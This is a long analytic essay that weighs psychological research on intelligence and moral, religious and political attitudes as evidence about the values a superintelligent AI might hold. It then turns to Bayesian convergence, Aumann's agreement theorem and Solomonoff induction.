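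Bostyn, De Keersmaecker and colleagues (2019), in *Bright mind, moral mind?*, tested this on 421 Belgian students and 254 North Americans recruited online. The students solved logic problems and the North Americans took a ten-word vocabulary test. Across the three studies, the correlation between intelligence and consequentialist judgement was −0.02. The researchers calculated that the data were 7.2 times as probable if there was no link as they were if the expected positive link existed. Someone who began with 50 per cent confidence in each possibility should therefore end up about 88 per cent confident that there is no link. (The factor depends on what one assumes about the size of the expected link, and ranged from 2.7 to almost 200 under other assumptions.)

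These dilemmas were imaginary, and the outcome of each choice was certain. Real moral decisions involve uncertainty, and intelligence might matter more there. Bostyn and colleagues also separate the ability to think hard from the willingness to do so. Some earlier studies had linked consequentialist answers to scores on a test of riddles with tempting wrong answers, which measures both. If that link is real, the willingness to think hard may explain it.

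People's actions may be better evidence of their values than their answers to a questionnaire. In *An inquiry into the relationship between intelligence and prosocial behavior*, Elinder and Erixson (2025) linked the intelligence test scores of about 1.2 million Swedish men to official records of their later charitable gifts, their voting and the cars in their households. The men had taken the tests at 18 or 19, when they enlisted for military service.

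Men with higher scores did more of everything the researchers counted as prosocial. In Elinder and Erixson's 2023 working paper, a man who scored one standard deviation higher was 7.1 percentage points more likely to have given to charity, 12.8 points more likely to have voted in the 2009 European Parliament election and 1.7 points more likely to live in a household with a car that ran on a cleaner fuel. Uppsala University's *Intelligence Linked to Behaviors That Benefit Society* (2025) gives these differences in relative terms as 40, 31 and 14 per cent.

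To check whether the abler men gave and voted more because their families had taught them to, Elinder and Erixson compared nearly 6,000 pairs of male twins, who had the same parents and usually the same schools. The gap in giving fell to 4.7 points and the gap in voting to 4.8, so shared background explained a good part of the link but not all of it. The result for cars was weaker. It barely reached statistical significance in the working paper and didn't reach it in the published version, according to Petrova (2026), in *Intelligence found to predict prosocial behaviors like voting and charitable giving*. Twins can differ in ways that affect both their test scores and their generosity, so this comparison doesn't prove that intelligence is the cause.

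The other weakness is that the data cover only some prosocial behaviours. Tax records include a gift to a major charity but not an afternoon spent helping a neighbour, and Elinder and Erixson accept that less intelligent people may be just as prosocial in ways the study couldn't measure. In laboratory games where people share money, some psychologists have found that more intelligent people gave more, some that they gave less, and some that intelligence made no difference.

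The British and Swedish findings can both be true, even though they seem to conflict. Suppose that 80 of 100 people with average test scores strongly agree that we should help strangers, and 20 of those 80 set up a donation. Among 100 higher-scoring people, suppose that only 70 strongly agree, but 28 of those 70 set up a donation. The higher-scoring group then endorses the principle less but gives more. Giving and voting take some organisation, and test scores may predict how organised people are. Higher-scoring people may also hesitate to agree strongly with a general moral statement because they can think of exceptions, even if they care just as much about the people it is meant to protect.

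This can't be the full explanation, because some of the Swedish evidence also comes from a questionnaire. Among 581 men who rated their own altruism from 0 to 10, those who scored one standard deviation higher on the intelligence test rated themselves 0.15 standard deviations higher. The type of question may matter, since rating your own altruism is closer to reporting what you are willing to do for others than to agreeing with a moral principle. Sweden and Britain may also differ.

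We also can't infer the abler men's final goals from their behaviour, because the tax register records the same donation whether a man gives to help others or to be admired. Elinder and Erixson list several theories of why intelligence might make people more generous. Abler people may understand better what others need. They may also find it easier to earn back what they give away, or see more clearly how a good reputation will benefit them.

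### Religion

The negative link between intelligence and religiosity is one of the oldest findings in this field, first reported in 1928. In 2013 Zuckerman, Silberman and Hall pooled 63 studies and found a correlation of about −0.24 between intelligence and the strength of religious belief among students and the general population. The link was weaker for religious behaviour, such as going to church. Zuckerman and colleagues reached much the same conclusion from 83 studies in 2020. Most of the samples were from Western countries.

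Zuckerman and colleagues proposed three explanations. Intelligent people may think more analytically and so distrust the intuitions that support religious belief. They may be less inclined to conform to the beliefs of those around them. Or they may need religion less, because intelligence gives them some of what religion gives others, such as self-control and a sense of being in charge of their lives.

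These explanations predict different things about other societies. If more intelligent people believe less because they resist conformity, they should be more religious than average in a country where nearly everyone is an atheist. If they believe less because they need religion less, their unbelief is no evidence about whether God exists, because it results from their circumstances. Of these explanations, only a habit of distrusting intuitions has much to do with reasoning about the question, and that habit would lead people away from true intuitions as well as false ones.

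In *The negative intelligence-religiosity link may be differentiated according to cognitive test g-loadings*, Dürlinger and Pietschnig (2026) examined whether the correlation between intelligence and religiosity depends on which intelligence test researchers use. Some tests are better than others at measuring g, the general ability that all mental tests seem to draw on to some extent. The average correlation with religiosity was −0.20 among studies with the best measures of g and +0.12 among those with the poorest. Dürlinger and Pietschnig take this as a tentative sign that intelligence influences religiosity and not the other way round. But a more accurate test would show a correlation more clearly whatever its cause, so this seems to be weak evidence about causes.

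They also analysed two large surveys of young Americans, which began with 12,686 and 8,984 people. The correlation between intelligence and religious belief was only −0.09 among Catholics and −0.06 among Protestants, and for religious behaviour it was close to zero. One possible reason for these weak correlations is that comparing Catholics only with other Catholics leaves out people who have given up religion entirely.

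The link also varies with age and education. *Meta-analyzing intelligence and religiosity associations*, an earlier paper by the same pair, found it strongest in general-population samples and weakest among people too young for college. Teenagers often go to their parents' church whether or not they agree with what they hear there. The Minnesota study found no link between intelligence and traditional values at 17, so in both cases the differences between more and less intelligent people seem to emerge mainly in adulthood.

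### Priorities among the gifted

People can agree that several things are valuable and still differ over which matters most. Lubinski, Schmidt and Benbow (1996) studied this in 203 Americans whose ability test scores had put them in the top 1 per cent as young adolescents. They took the Study of Values at about 13 and again 20 years later. In this test, people choose between activities and get six scores for how much they value truth, usefulness, beauty, other people, power and religion. The total is fixed, so a higher score for one value means a lower score for another.

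The participants had different priorities and did not become more alike as they grew up, which is evidence against the idea that great ability leads people to the same priorities. Some put the pursuit of truth first, while others put beauty or religion first, and their priorities at 13 moderately predicted their priorities at 33. The boys and girls also differed on average. The study had no comparison group of average ability, so it can't show whether gifted people vary more or less than others. Everyone's scores on the six values also add up to the same total, so they can't show whether someone cares passionately about all six or hardly cares about any.

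Anglim and Marty gave a values questionnaire and several ability tests to 15,552 Australian job applicants. Abler applicants placed more value on independence, on the welfare of the people close to them and on the welfare of everyone, and less on security, tradition and conformity. This seems to conflict with the British finding that abler people endorse care less strongly, but the distinction between ranking values and endorsing them may also help to explain this difference. Researchers who use this values questionnaire usually subtract each person's average rating, which leaves only relative priorities. Someone who rates every value lower than her neighbour does can still rank kindness higher.

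Job applicants also have a reason to look good, and the cleverer ones may be better at guessing which answers an employer wants. PsyPost's *Intelligent individuals tend to value self directedness and benevolence, study finds* describes all of the associations between intelligence and values as weak.

### Favouring one's own side

Stanovich, West and Toplak (2013) reviewed research on "myside bias", the tendency to evaluate and look for evidence in ways that favour what a person already believes. They concluded that the size of this bias has very little to do with intelligence.

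In one experiment, Stanovich and West told American students about a German car that was eight times as likely as an ordinary family car to kill the occupants of another car in a crash. About three-quarters of the students thought the United States should ban it. Other students read about an American car with the same record, and only about half of them thought Germany should ban it. Students with high scores on the SAT, a college admissions test, showed this bias about as strongly as those with lower scores.

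Most participants in this research were university students, whose abilities vary less than the general population's, which makes any link with intelligence harder to detect. Some of what looks like bias may also be reasonable, since a person with good evidence for a belief should be suspicious of a single study that contradicts it. That doesn't justify the bias in the car example, though, because the accident figures were the same in both cases.

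Higher cognitive ability may even go with stronger partisanship. In two national surveys covering 9,035 Americans in total, people with higher cognitive ability expressed more hostility towards groups on the opposite side of politics and more favour towards groups on their own. We can't tell from this whether they were better at finding arguments for their side or just followed politics more closely. But it suggests that able people who start with different views won't necessarily converge.

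### How much the scores leave open

Most of these effects are about the same size, though researchers report them in different ways. The Swedish result for charity is equivalent to a correlation of roughly 0.19 on the scale used for the other studies. The reported 40 per cent rise in giving looks larger because only about 17 per cent of the men gave at all. For voting, the correlation is about 0.26. The link with religious belief is of similar strength, the link with economic views is much weaker, and the link with consequentialist judgement is close to zero.

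Imperfect tests make correlations look smaller than they are. If an intelligence test has a reliability of 0.8, where 1 would mean no random error, and an attitude questionnaire has a reliability of 0.7, an observed correlation of 0.20 would correspond to a true one of 0.20 / √(0.8 × 0.7), or about 0.27. This correction raises the estimated chance that the more intelligent of two random people holds the attitude more strongly from 56 per cent to only about 59 per cent.

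The effects also depend on where and how people grew up. In Minnesota, intelligence is linked to social attitudes among people who attended college but not among those who didn't. Dawson's *What Childhood Leaves Behind*, a study of 24,140 people in Britain, found that the link between ability and trust in other people was weaker after a disadvantaged childhood. PsyPost's *Intelligence makes people more trusting but early hardship cuts this benefit* reports that it was about half as strong. A person from a rough neighbourhood may have good reasons to be wary, however clever they are. Krolo and colleagues suggest that Germany's political culture may have drawn gifted and average people towards similar views.

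When intelligence correlates only weakly with an attitude, able people differ on it almost as much as everyone else does. If the correlation is r and the relationship is linear, the standard deviation of the attitude among people with the same test score is √(1 − r²) times that of the whole population. For r = 0.2 this is 0.98, so opinion among people with an IQ of exactly 136 would be only 2 per cent less spread out than in the whole population. The Marburg data fit this well. The standard deviation on the left-right scale was 1.62 among the gifted, 1.64 among the average group and 1.61 in a large survey of the German public. Given their average of 4.40 and this spread, about a quarter of the gifted adults would have placed themselves to the right of the scale's midpoint.

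## Why do comparisons with genius persuade, and where do they fail?

We can learn only a little about a person's beliefs and values from an intelligence test. Many people still find it natural to expect a brilliant machine to share the outlook of brilliant humans, partly because of how people judge each other.

When we meet a stranger, we want to know whether they mean us harm and whether they are capable of it. Psychologists treat these as separate judgements, of morality and competence, but each affects the other. Myers and Everett cite an experiment by Stellar and Willer in which people rated someone who had behaved immorally as less competent, even though they also said that moral character should be irrelevant to job performance. The belief that learning improves people morally is widespread too. Aaronson, quoted in *The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true*, complains that anyone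 who accepts a practical version of that thesis can't see education as a way to make people morally better.

### What people expect of an intelligent machine

Myers and Everett tested whether people judge machines in the same way. They ran nine studies with 3,895 participants, most of them British, and registered their plans before collecting data. In one of the four pilot studies, the intelligent system had made a breakthrough in vaccine research, which might have made it sound benevolent. The later studies therefore described intelligence in general terms.

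In one of these, 695 people read about either a man called Tom or an AI system called OmegaAI. Some read that experts had rated his or its intelligence as extremely high, and others read that they had rated it as very low. Participants expected both Tom and OmegaAI to be more moral when described as highly intelligent. The description of intelligence accounted for about 11 per cent of the variation in the morality ratings, after allowing for the other factors in the analysis.

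In another study, 739 participants each rated either Tom or OmegaAI twice, first when the character had very low intelligence and again after its intelligence became superhuman. Tom became smarter by taking a pill, and OmegaAI through a breakthrough in machine learning by engineers. On a seven-point scale, the average moral rating rose by about 0.2 points for Tom and 1.1 for OmegaAI.

"Moral" could just mean knowing what people consider right and wrong, and a more intelligent system might well know more about that. Myers and Everett therefore split morality into competence (understanding moral norms, predicting good and bad outcomes, explaining judgements) and motivation (wanting to help, avoid harm and be fair). They also told participants that "intelligence" meant only the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever those were. They then repeated the experiment with the sudden boost in intelligence.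 The average changes, worked out from their published coefficients, were as follows:

| Rating (1 to 7) | Change for Tom | Change for OmegaAI |
|---|---|---|
| Moral competence | +2.4 | +2.5 |
| Moral motivation | +0.8 | +1.8 |
| Trustworthiness | +0.2 (not significant) | +2.0 |
| Dangerousness | +0.5 | −0.4 |

Participants expected a machine that had become better at achieving any goal to also care more about others, and they expected this more strongly of the machine than of the man. Myers and Everett find the difference surprising, because humans depend on cooperation and so have more reason than a machine to combine intelligence with morality.

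The contrast may come partly from the two characters' starting points. Before the boost, participants trusted OmegaAI about 1.8 points less than Tom, and the boost only brought it level with him. A very unintelligent program may also seem to have no motives, in which case a low rating for moral motivation doesn't mean people think it is selfish. None of the studies compared a machine as clever as Einstein with one that was far cleverer, so they can't show whether people expect kindness to keep rising beyond the human range.

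Higher intelligence made AI seem more dangerous to participants in four of the nine studies and less dangerous in two, and it made no measurable difference in others. In the final study, 365 people said directly how they thought a boost in intelligence would change AI, and they expected it to become both more trustworthy and more dangerous. Myers and Everett suggest that people see a cleverer machine as better able to do harm but less inclined to.

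These were brief descriptions of imaginary characters, and people who knew little else about OmegaAI had to base their answers on something. Some may also have assumed that its developers would make it ethical, although Myers and Everett think this is a poor explanation, because the only change they described was a breakthrough in intelligence. Other researchers, however, have found that people associate superhuman intelligence with immorality when a human gains it from a brain implant or similar technology. People therefore don't always link intelligence with goodness, but they do so readily enough that we should be wary when a conclusion about superintelligence feels obvious.

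### A country of geniuses

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, imagined AI that was smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, could work alone for days or weeks, and ran as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He called this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he put the country's population at 50 million, each much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, and asked what a national security adviser should worry about if it suddenly appeared. The comparison has often been repeated, including in Fortune (2026) and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

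Amodei uses the comparison mainly to show how powerful such systems could be, and he doesn't infer that they would be kind. He warns that their motivations could range from completely obedient to "strange and alien", and his imaginary adviser first asks what the country of geniuses wants. But the word "geniuses" makes us think of people, and some readers will probably assume, without noticing, that the systems have human motives.

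Still, there is a good case for starting from humans. They are the only general intelligences we know well, and someone who has seen one example of a thing should usually base a guess about the next on it. There is no obvious way to count possible minds, and different ways would give different answers, so treating all possible minds as equally likely would not clearly be more neutral.

AI systems also learn from human writing. Amodei says they absorb a vast range of humanlike motivations from it, and that later training is thought to select among these more than create new ones. In 2012, Bostrom accepted that a digital copy of a human brain might inherit the person's motivations and keep some of them even after becoming superintelligent, although the copying or later enhancement could corrupt them. A language model isn't a copy of a brain, but if it gets its values from human text, we have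 more reason to expect humanlike values from it than from a machine that has never encountered anything human.

This defence supports a comparison with humans in general more than with geniuses. AI systems learn from Einstein's works, but also from war propaganda and arguments on internet forums. Amodei worries that science fiction about AI rebelling against humanity could influence how systems expect to behave. It is also unclear why matching brilliant authors in ability would lead a system to have similar values.

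Human influence can also fade as a system improves. *Metaphors for AI, and why I don’t like them* (2023) describes how the Go program AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves of human players, then surpassed them by playing against itself. Later, a program reached superior play without using any human games. What a system learns from people at the start may therefore explain little of what it can do later. This is evidence about skill, not values, because the goal of winning was fixed throughout.

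### Extending a human trend

Suppose that people with higher IQs tend to hold some view a little less strongly, with a correlation of −0.2. This is about the size of the links with religious belief and right-wing attitudes. If the relationship is a straight line, and we measure both IQ and the view in standard deviations from the average, then

predicted strength of the view = −0.2 × IQ

People with an IQ of 145 are three standard deviations above the average, so they are predicted to be, on average, 0.6 standard deviations below the mean on the view. But they differ among themselves almost as much as everyone else, with a standard deviation of 0.98. If the view is normally distributed, about 27 per cent of them hold it more strongly than the average person.

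For a mind 50 standard deviations above the average, the same formula gives −10. No human is that far below the mean, since on a normal curve only about one person in 10²³ would be. The spread around the prediction is still 0.98, so practically every such mind would reject the view more firmly than any human ever has. We have gone from a weak tendency with many exceptions to being nearly certain about machines, without using any evidence about machines.

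The prediction may not be a possible answer. On a questionnaire scored from 1 to 7, with an average of 4 and a standard deviation of 1.2, a result 10 standard deviations below the average would be −8.

This assumes the line stays straight. Suppose it bends slightly, so that the prediction is −0.2 × IQ + 0.01 × IQ², with IQ again in standard deviations. At an IQ of 145, this gives −0.51 instead of −0.60, a difference too small for a study of 87 gifted adults, such as the German one described earlier, to detect. But at 50 standard deviations, the new formula gives +15 instead of −10. The two formulas fit the human data about equally well but give opposite predictions for the machine.

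Even a strong trend can mislead us when we extend it beyond the cases we have observed. Children between the ages of 5 and 10 grow about 6 centimetres a year, and anyone who extended that trend to age 50 would expect 50-year-olds to be nearly four metres tall. We know better because we have seen adults and partly understand why growth stops. Nobody has seen a superintelligence, and psychologists disagree about what causes the correlations found in humans. In the Minnesota study, intelligence predicted a shift away from traditional values only among people who went to college. To extend that result to a machine, we would have to know which part of college was responsible and whether the machine's training included anything like it.

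### Where the IQ scale ends

The phrase "50 standard deviations above the average" has no clear meaning either. IQ scores only rank people, and the top person among eight billion would score about 195. A score of 200 would correspond to one person in roughly 78 billion, nearly ten times the number of people alive. Fifty standard deviations above the average would be an IQ of 850, or one person in about 10⁵⁴⁵. The observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms, so no population could ever be large enough to give that score a meaning.

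Scores well below 195 are already doubtful. Test publishers calibrate their tests on samples of a few thousand people, which usually include nobody at the one-in-a-million level. They have to assume the normal curve still applies where they have no data.

A rank also doesn't show how far apart two competitors are. A car would come first in the Olympic 100 metres, just as the fastest sprinter would if there were no car. Similarly, ranking a superintelligence above every human wouldn't show whether the gap was small or enormous.

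Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue that any scale we might use in place of IQ to measure amounts of intelligence would be arbitrary, because someone has to decide how much each ability counts. Imagine a system that scores 10 at mathematics and 2 at judging people, and a person who scores 5 and 6. If both abilities count equally, the system has the higher average, 6 to 5.5. If judging people counts double, the person has the higher average, about 5.7 to 4.7, and no fact about the two of them determines which weighting is correct.

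This objection is weaker against superintelligence than against present AI systems. A machine that scored higher than the person at both abilities would rank higher however we weighted them, and a superintelligence is by definition ahead in practically every intellectual field. But the size of its lead would still depend on the weights, and any argument of the form "twice as intelligent, so twice as kind" relies on a figure for that size.

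Chilson and Schwitzgebel also warn against assuming that abilities go together in machines as they do in us. A person who is very good at verbal and visual puzzles is usually good at many other tasks, which is why an IQ test can be informative about people. Language models can score above the human average on such tests but lack other abilities that a person with the same score would have. Chilson and Schwitzgebel call this kind of mind a "strange intelligence", one that combines superhuman ability at some tasks with mistakes few humans would make. A genius, by contrast, is an extreme case of what they call "familiar intelligence".

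### What every genius has in common

In *My Childhood Role Model* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, describes two scales of intelligence. The everyday scale runs from the village idiot to Einstein. On the scale he prefers, the mouse, the chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein are all near the low end, the last two very close together, and the scale extends far beyond Einstein. He argues that Einstein and the village idiot have the same brain parts, including a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, so their brains differ much less in design from each other than either does from a chimpanzee's.

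When Yudkowsky showed this scale at a conference in 2006, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter objected that Einstein should be "way off on the right". Hofstadter had a point if the scale is meant to show what a mind can achieve. Einstein discovered general relativity, which the village idiot would not have done in a thousand years. Shared brain parts are weak evidence of similar ability, since mice also have a hippocampus and a cerebellum. Bostrom, who compared Hannah Arendt's brain with Benny Hill's to make a point similar to Yudkowsky's, accepts that differences which look small can have profound effects.

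For predicting values, though, the similarities matter more than the gap in achievement. Both Einstein and the village idiot grew up depending on adults, got hungry, feared pain and wanted other people to like them. bob unwin9, a commenter on Yudkowsky's essay, added that both learned their native language without formal teaching and could work out what other people believed and wanted. Every genius has had this background, so we can't tell from geniuses alone which of their values come from intelligence and which from being human.

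We also hear only about certain geniuses. To become famous for physics, a person usually has to get through school, find teachers and persuade colleagues to take the work seriously. Someone equally brilliant who refused to cooperate with anyone would be less likely to appear in the history books. Famous scientists are therefore more sociable, as a group, than brilliant people in general, and AI companies don't select their systems in the same way.

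Statisticians have a formula for how much we can learn from observations that resemble each other. If n observations each have a correlation of ρ with the others, they are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones when we estimate an average. Suppose that half of all the variation in values among possible minds is between kinds of mind, and half is between individuals of the same kind. Then ρ is 0.5, and the values of eight billion humans tell us only as much about the average mind as two minds picked independently would. Collecting more biographies of great scientists would hardly improve on that. The true value of ρ could be much lower or much higher, and we can't estimate it from humans, because that would require at least one other kind of mind to compare them with.

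People often mistake their own reactions to a situation for features of it. Bostrom borrows an example from Yudkowsky about old science-fiction magazines, whose covers showed monstrous aliens carrying off attractive women in torn dresses. The artists apparently assumed that a giant insect would be attracted to the same women they were. Someone who feels that kindness is simply the intelligent response to suffering may be making the same mistake.

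According to Bostrom, an AI system could differ from us even more than an alien. We could guess that an evolved alien would care about food, injury or offspring, and perhaps about its reputation if its species were social. An artificial mind need not care about any of these for its own sake. We need evidence from actual systems to know how far training on human text changes this.

### Faster, more numerous or better

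"Smarter than Einstein" could describe a system that thinks faster than Einstein, runs as many copies, or has better quality thinking. Amodei lists these as separate properties of powerful AI, but the phrase "country of geniuses" combines them.

At 100 times human speed, a system could do the thinking of a 40-year career in less than five months. Speed alone wouldn't let it reach conclusions that the same mind couldn't have reached slowly. A copy of von Neumann that ran 100 times faster would calculate the results of a nuclear war sooner, but we would have no reason to expect it to have different views about whether to start one, unless more time to reflect would have changed his mind. The comparison with a genius is therefore quite good for a fast system that otherwise resembles that genius.

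An AI can run as many copies at once, which no person can do. A company or a research community is a better comparison, but its members have different educations and notice different mistakes. Fortune's wording, that the country would have the knowledge of 50 million Nobel Prize winners, suggests such a community. But the 1,000 or so people who have won a Nobel Prize knew different things, while 50 million copies of one AI model would begin with the same knowledge and blind spots.

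The difference affects how much we should trust a consensus. Suppose an expert is right about some kind of question 70 per cent of the time. If 101 such experts vote and their errors are independent, the majority will be right more than 99.9 per cent of the time. If the voters are instead equally accurate copies of one system that always make the same errors, the majority will be right only 70 per cent of the time, however many copies vote. Real copies would differ somewhat, because they would work on different tasks and see different evidence, but their agreement on a moral or political question would still be much weaker evidence than the agreement of 50 million separate people.

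People usually admire geniuses for the quality of their thinking. Einstein found a new way to think about space and time, rather than just working through other physicists' ideas more quickly. A superintelligence might do the same in many fields at once. Of the ways it could surpass us, quality of thought is the one most comparable to human genius, but its effect on a worldview is also the hardest to foresee, because we can't describe in advance a concept that nobody has thought of.

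### Ants and the questions they cannot ask

In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer uses a thought experiment to show what a very large gap in intelligence might be like. He imagines that ants have somehow made humans serve the ants' interests, as the ants understand them, and he writes short memoirs by these humans.

In the first memoir, the humans build bridges for the ants and kill anteaters with spears. When a disease destroys the colonies, the humans are helpless because they have only done tasks that ants can understand and have never studied biology. In the second, the humans have more freedom and find killing anteaters deeply satisfying, so they breed anteaters on huge farms and release them next to the colonies so that humans can kill them. The ants would hate this if they understood it, but they couldn't have ruled it out beforehand because they have no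 concept of a farm and nobody could explain one to them.

In the last memoir, the humans try to do what the ants would want if they knew everything humans know. A Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences decides that some ants would like to travel at almost the speed of light, so that time would pass more slowly for them and they could watch other colonies develop quickly. Its members disagree, and there is no obvious way to settle the matter. An ant that understood relativity would be so different from a real ant that, as Conitzer points out, the question of what ants would want may have no meaning.

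When we try to guess a superintelligence's worldview, we tend to ask whether it would be religious, on the left, or in favour of democracy. These questions make sense for a human genius, who lives in our society and argues in the same terms as we do, but they may not make sense for a mind very different from ours. For example, "one person, one vote" is a clear principle as long as nobody can turn into a million people overnight. Software could copy itself, and Bostrom, who is writing about how to direct a superintelligence, adds that advanced software agents might also swap memories. A superintelligence might therefore divide up the issue in a way that we have no words for, rather than accept or reject the principle.

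Humans, unlike ants, can learn ideas that they could never have discovered. Newton never encountered the idea of nuclear deterrence, but a good teacher could have explained it to him in an afternoon. If a superintelligence could explain its thoughts to us, the gap between us would be more like the one between Newton and a modern physicist than the one between ants and humans. Conitzer considers this possibility, in which AI understands every subject at a level that a very talented person could just about reach in one subject after a lifetime of study. He can't see how we could be confident of it, and suggests that quantum physics may already be near the limit of what humans can grasp intuitively.

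He also admits that the analogy is imperfect. Humans and ants both evolved, whereas people make AI. Ants did not teach us our concepts, but a system trained on human writing would at least start with ideas such as ownership, fairness and voting, even if it later found them inadequate. The size of the gap is therefore uncertain, and how much we can learn from genius depends on it.

### Where the comparison still helps

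Human geniuses set a lower bound on what is possible. Von Neumann's brain, like anyone's, ran on roughly 20 watts, so his mathematical ability can't require exotic physics that no machine could use. By definition, a superintelligence would be at least as good at mathematics as he was. Yudkowsky objects to people who also treat Einstein as an upper bound, and nothing about Einstein justifies that.

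Some of the limits on geniuses would also apply to a superintelligence. Amodei notes that particle physicists are very ingenious but have too little data to choose between their theories. He doubts that superintelligence would help them do drastically better, except perhaps by getting a bigger particle accelerator built sooner. When brilliant people fail for lack of evidence, we can reasonably expect a more brilliant mind with the same evidence to remain uncertain, but we can't expect it to share the failures they owe to tiredness, bias or limited working memory.

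Individual cases such as Shirō Ishii's still refute the claim that great intelligence guarantees kindness in people. Someone could reply that intelligence guarantees kindness only above the human range. No biography can disprove that, but anyone who says it can no longer argue from gifted humans and needs a different argument.

Finally, studies of gifted people can suggest what to look for in a machine. Suppose intelligent people are less religious because they conform less to the people around them. We could then check whether more capable AI systems are less likely to repeat their users' opinions. If they aren't, that explanation gives us no reason to expect that a superintelligence would be an atheist.

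## On which questions would greater intelligence bring agreement?

Gifted humans are an uncertain guide to what a superintelligence would believe. Another way to predict its beliefs, leaving its goals aside, is to ask which questions have answers that any good reasoner would eventually accept. A superintelligence would probably share any view that very capable minds would reach from different starting points, but where such minds would still disagree, its view will depend on where it starts.

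### How evidence brings minds together

Suppose that Ana is 90 per cent confident in a claim and Ben is only 10 per cent confident. When they observe something relevant, each should update by Bayes' rule:

new odds = old odds × P(observation | claim true) / P(observation | claim false)

Ana and Ben now make ten independent observations, each twice as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Each observation doubles their odds, so all ten multiply them by 1,024. Ana's odds rise from 9:1 to 9,216:1, a probability of about 0.9999. Ben's rise from 1:9 to about 114:1, or 0.991. The gap between them shrinks from 80 percentage points to less than one. Someone who started at one in a million would need about 20 such observations to reach even odds.

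If the observations are equally likely whether the claim is true or false, the ratio is 1 and the odds never change. Ana stays at 0.9 and Ben at 0.1, however many observations they make. Greater intelligence wouldn't help them, because the observations contain no evidence about the claim.

They also have to agree on what an observation would mean. Suppose both start at 0.5 and read ten newspaper reports in favour of the claim. Ana trusts the newspaper and thinks each report is twice as likely if the claim is true. Ben thinks the editors usually print the opposite of the truth, so he considers each report half as likely if the claim is true. Ana ends at 0.999 and Ben at 0.001, although neither made a mistake in arithmetic. Checking the newspaper's record could help, but only if they agree on what counts as a good record.

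### What the convergence theorems prove

In 1962 the statisticians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a general result about people like Ana and Ben, who have different priors and watch the same endless stream of data. If each gives some probability to every possibility that the other does, both should be certain that their forecasts of the rest of the stream will become as close as you like. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* explains that a weaker result holds if the condition is met in only one direction. If Ben gives some probability to every possibility that Ana does, but not vice versa, Ana can be certain that their forecasts will converge, but Ben can't.

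Parmigiani (2012), in *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory*, sums up the theorem as agreement among all agents who are rational and "not too opinionated". This condition is stricter than it sounds, because the agents have to share their certainties, including those about the infinite future. Suppose Ana is certain that a coin has a 50 per cent chance of landing heads on each toss, and Ben is certain the chance is 60 per cent. Neither rules out any finite sequence of tosses, but Ana is certain that heads will make up half of the tosses in the long run, and Ben gives this no chance. After a million tosses they will still be forecasting 50 and 60 per cent.

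Even when they converge, it may not be on the truth. Suppose both are unsure how biased the coin is but certain that the tosses are independent. If a hidden magnet makes the coin alternate between heads and tails, both will end up forecasting about a 50 per cent chance of heads on every toss and will never notice the pattern.

The theorem also covers only forecasts of the data. If two theories make exactly the same forecasts, people can agree about everything they will ever observe and still disagree about which theory is true.

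Aumann (1976) proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* that if two people have the same prior, and their updated probabilities for some event are common knowledge, then those probabilities are equal. "Common knowledge" means that both know the probabilities, each knows that the other knows them, each knows that the other knows this, and so on without end. The result holds even if the two people have seen different evidence and tell each other only their conclusions.

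It isn't enough for each to know the other's probability, as Aumann shows with an example that can be retold with cards. Someone draws one of four cards, numbered 1 to 4. Ana learns only whether the card is in the lower pair (1 or 2) or the upper pair (3 or 4). Ben learns only whether it is the 4. Both are asked how likely it is that the card is 1 or 4. If the card is 1, Ana should answer 1/2 and Ben 1/3. Each can work out the other's answer, yet the answers differ. The answers are not common knowledge because, as far as Ben knows, the card could be 3, and Ana would then be unable to tell whether Ben's answer was 1/3 or 1.

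Ana and Ben come to agree by telling each other their answers. Ben announces 1/3, which shows that the card isn't 4. Ana already knew that, so she still answers 1/2. If the card had been 3, she would now have answered 0. Ben therefore concludes that the card is 1 or 2, and changes his answer to 1/2.

The proof depends on the shared prior. The economist John Harsanyi argued that rational people should have the same prior, since only different information could justify assigning different probabilities. Aumann points out that his theorem might count as evidence against this, because people who respect each other's judgement often keep disagreeing. But they may suspect each other of systematic biases. Two superintelligences would presumably have fewer biases than we do. If they still disagreed after a full exchange of views, different priors would be the most likely explanation.

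### Is there one correct prior?

If rationality required one particular prior, every ideally rational mind with the same evidence would have the same beliefs. The best-known candidate comes from Ray Solomonoff, who in 1964 described an idealised method of prediction now called Solomonoff induction. It treats each possible explanation of the data as a computer program that prints the data, and gives shorter programs more weight. The prior probability of a string of data b is

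λ(b) = Σ 2^(−length of program)

where the sum covers the programs that make a chosen universal computer print something beginning with b. (A universal computer can run any program, and the sum leaves out programs that merely add unused digits to a shorter one.) Each extra binary digit halves a program's weight, so a program of 20 digits counts 1,024 times as much as one of 30.

*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) illustrates the idea with a string that starts with ten zeros. In an ordinary programming language, "print zeros forever" is a shorter program than "print ten zeros, then ones forever", so the method favours another zero. But someone could design a language in which the second instruction is a single basic command and the first takes several lines. A system using this language would predict a one. Simplicity depends on the language, and the method gives no reason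 to prefer ours.

*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) gives the usual reply, that the choice of language matters only for short strings, and that one can begin by feeding in everything science already knows. A rough calculation supports this. If a program of 100 binary digits can translate one language into another, their priors differ by a factor of at most 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. About 100 observations of the kind Ana and Ben made would cancel that difference. *The Relativity of Induction* (2020) counters that for any finite amount of data, some language's prior would outweigh it. Both points are correct, so two systems with fairly ordinary languages will agree about whatever they have observed many times, but the choice of language can still decide a question on which they have little data.

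*Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) shows that averaging over all languages, rather than choosing one, leads back to the same class of priors, and someone still has to decide how much weight each language gets. *Ultimate Intelligence Part I* (2015) proposes the universe itself as the reference computer, but an agent would have to know a good deal of physics before it could use that standard. According to the same paper, Solomonoff considered subjectivity desirable, because the choice of computer lets a reasoner use what it already knows.

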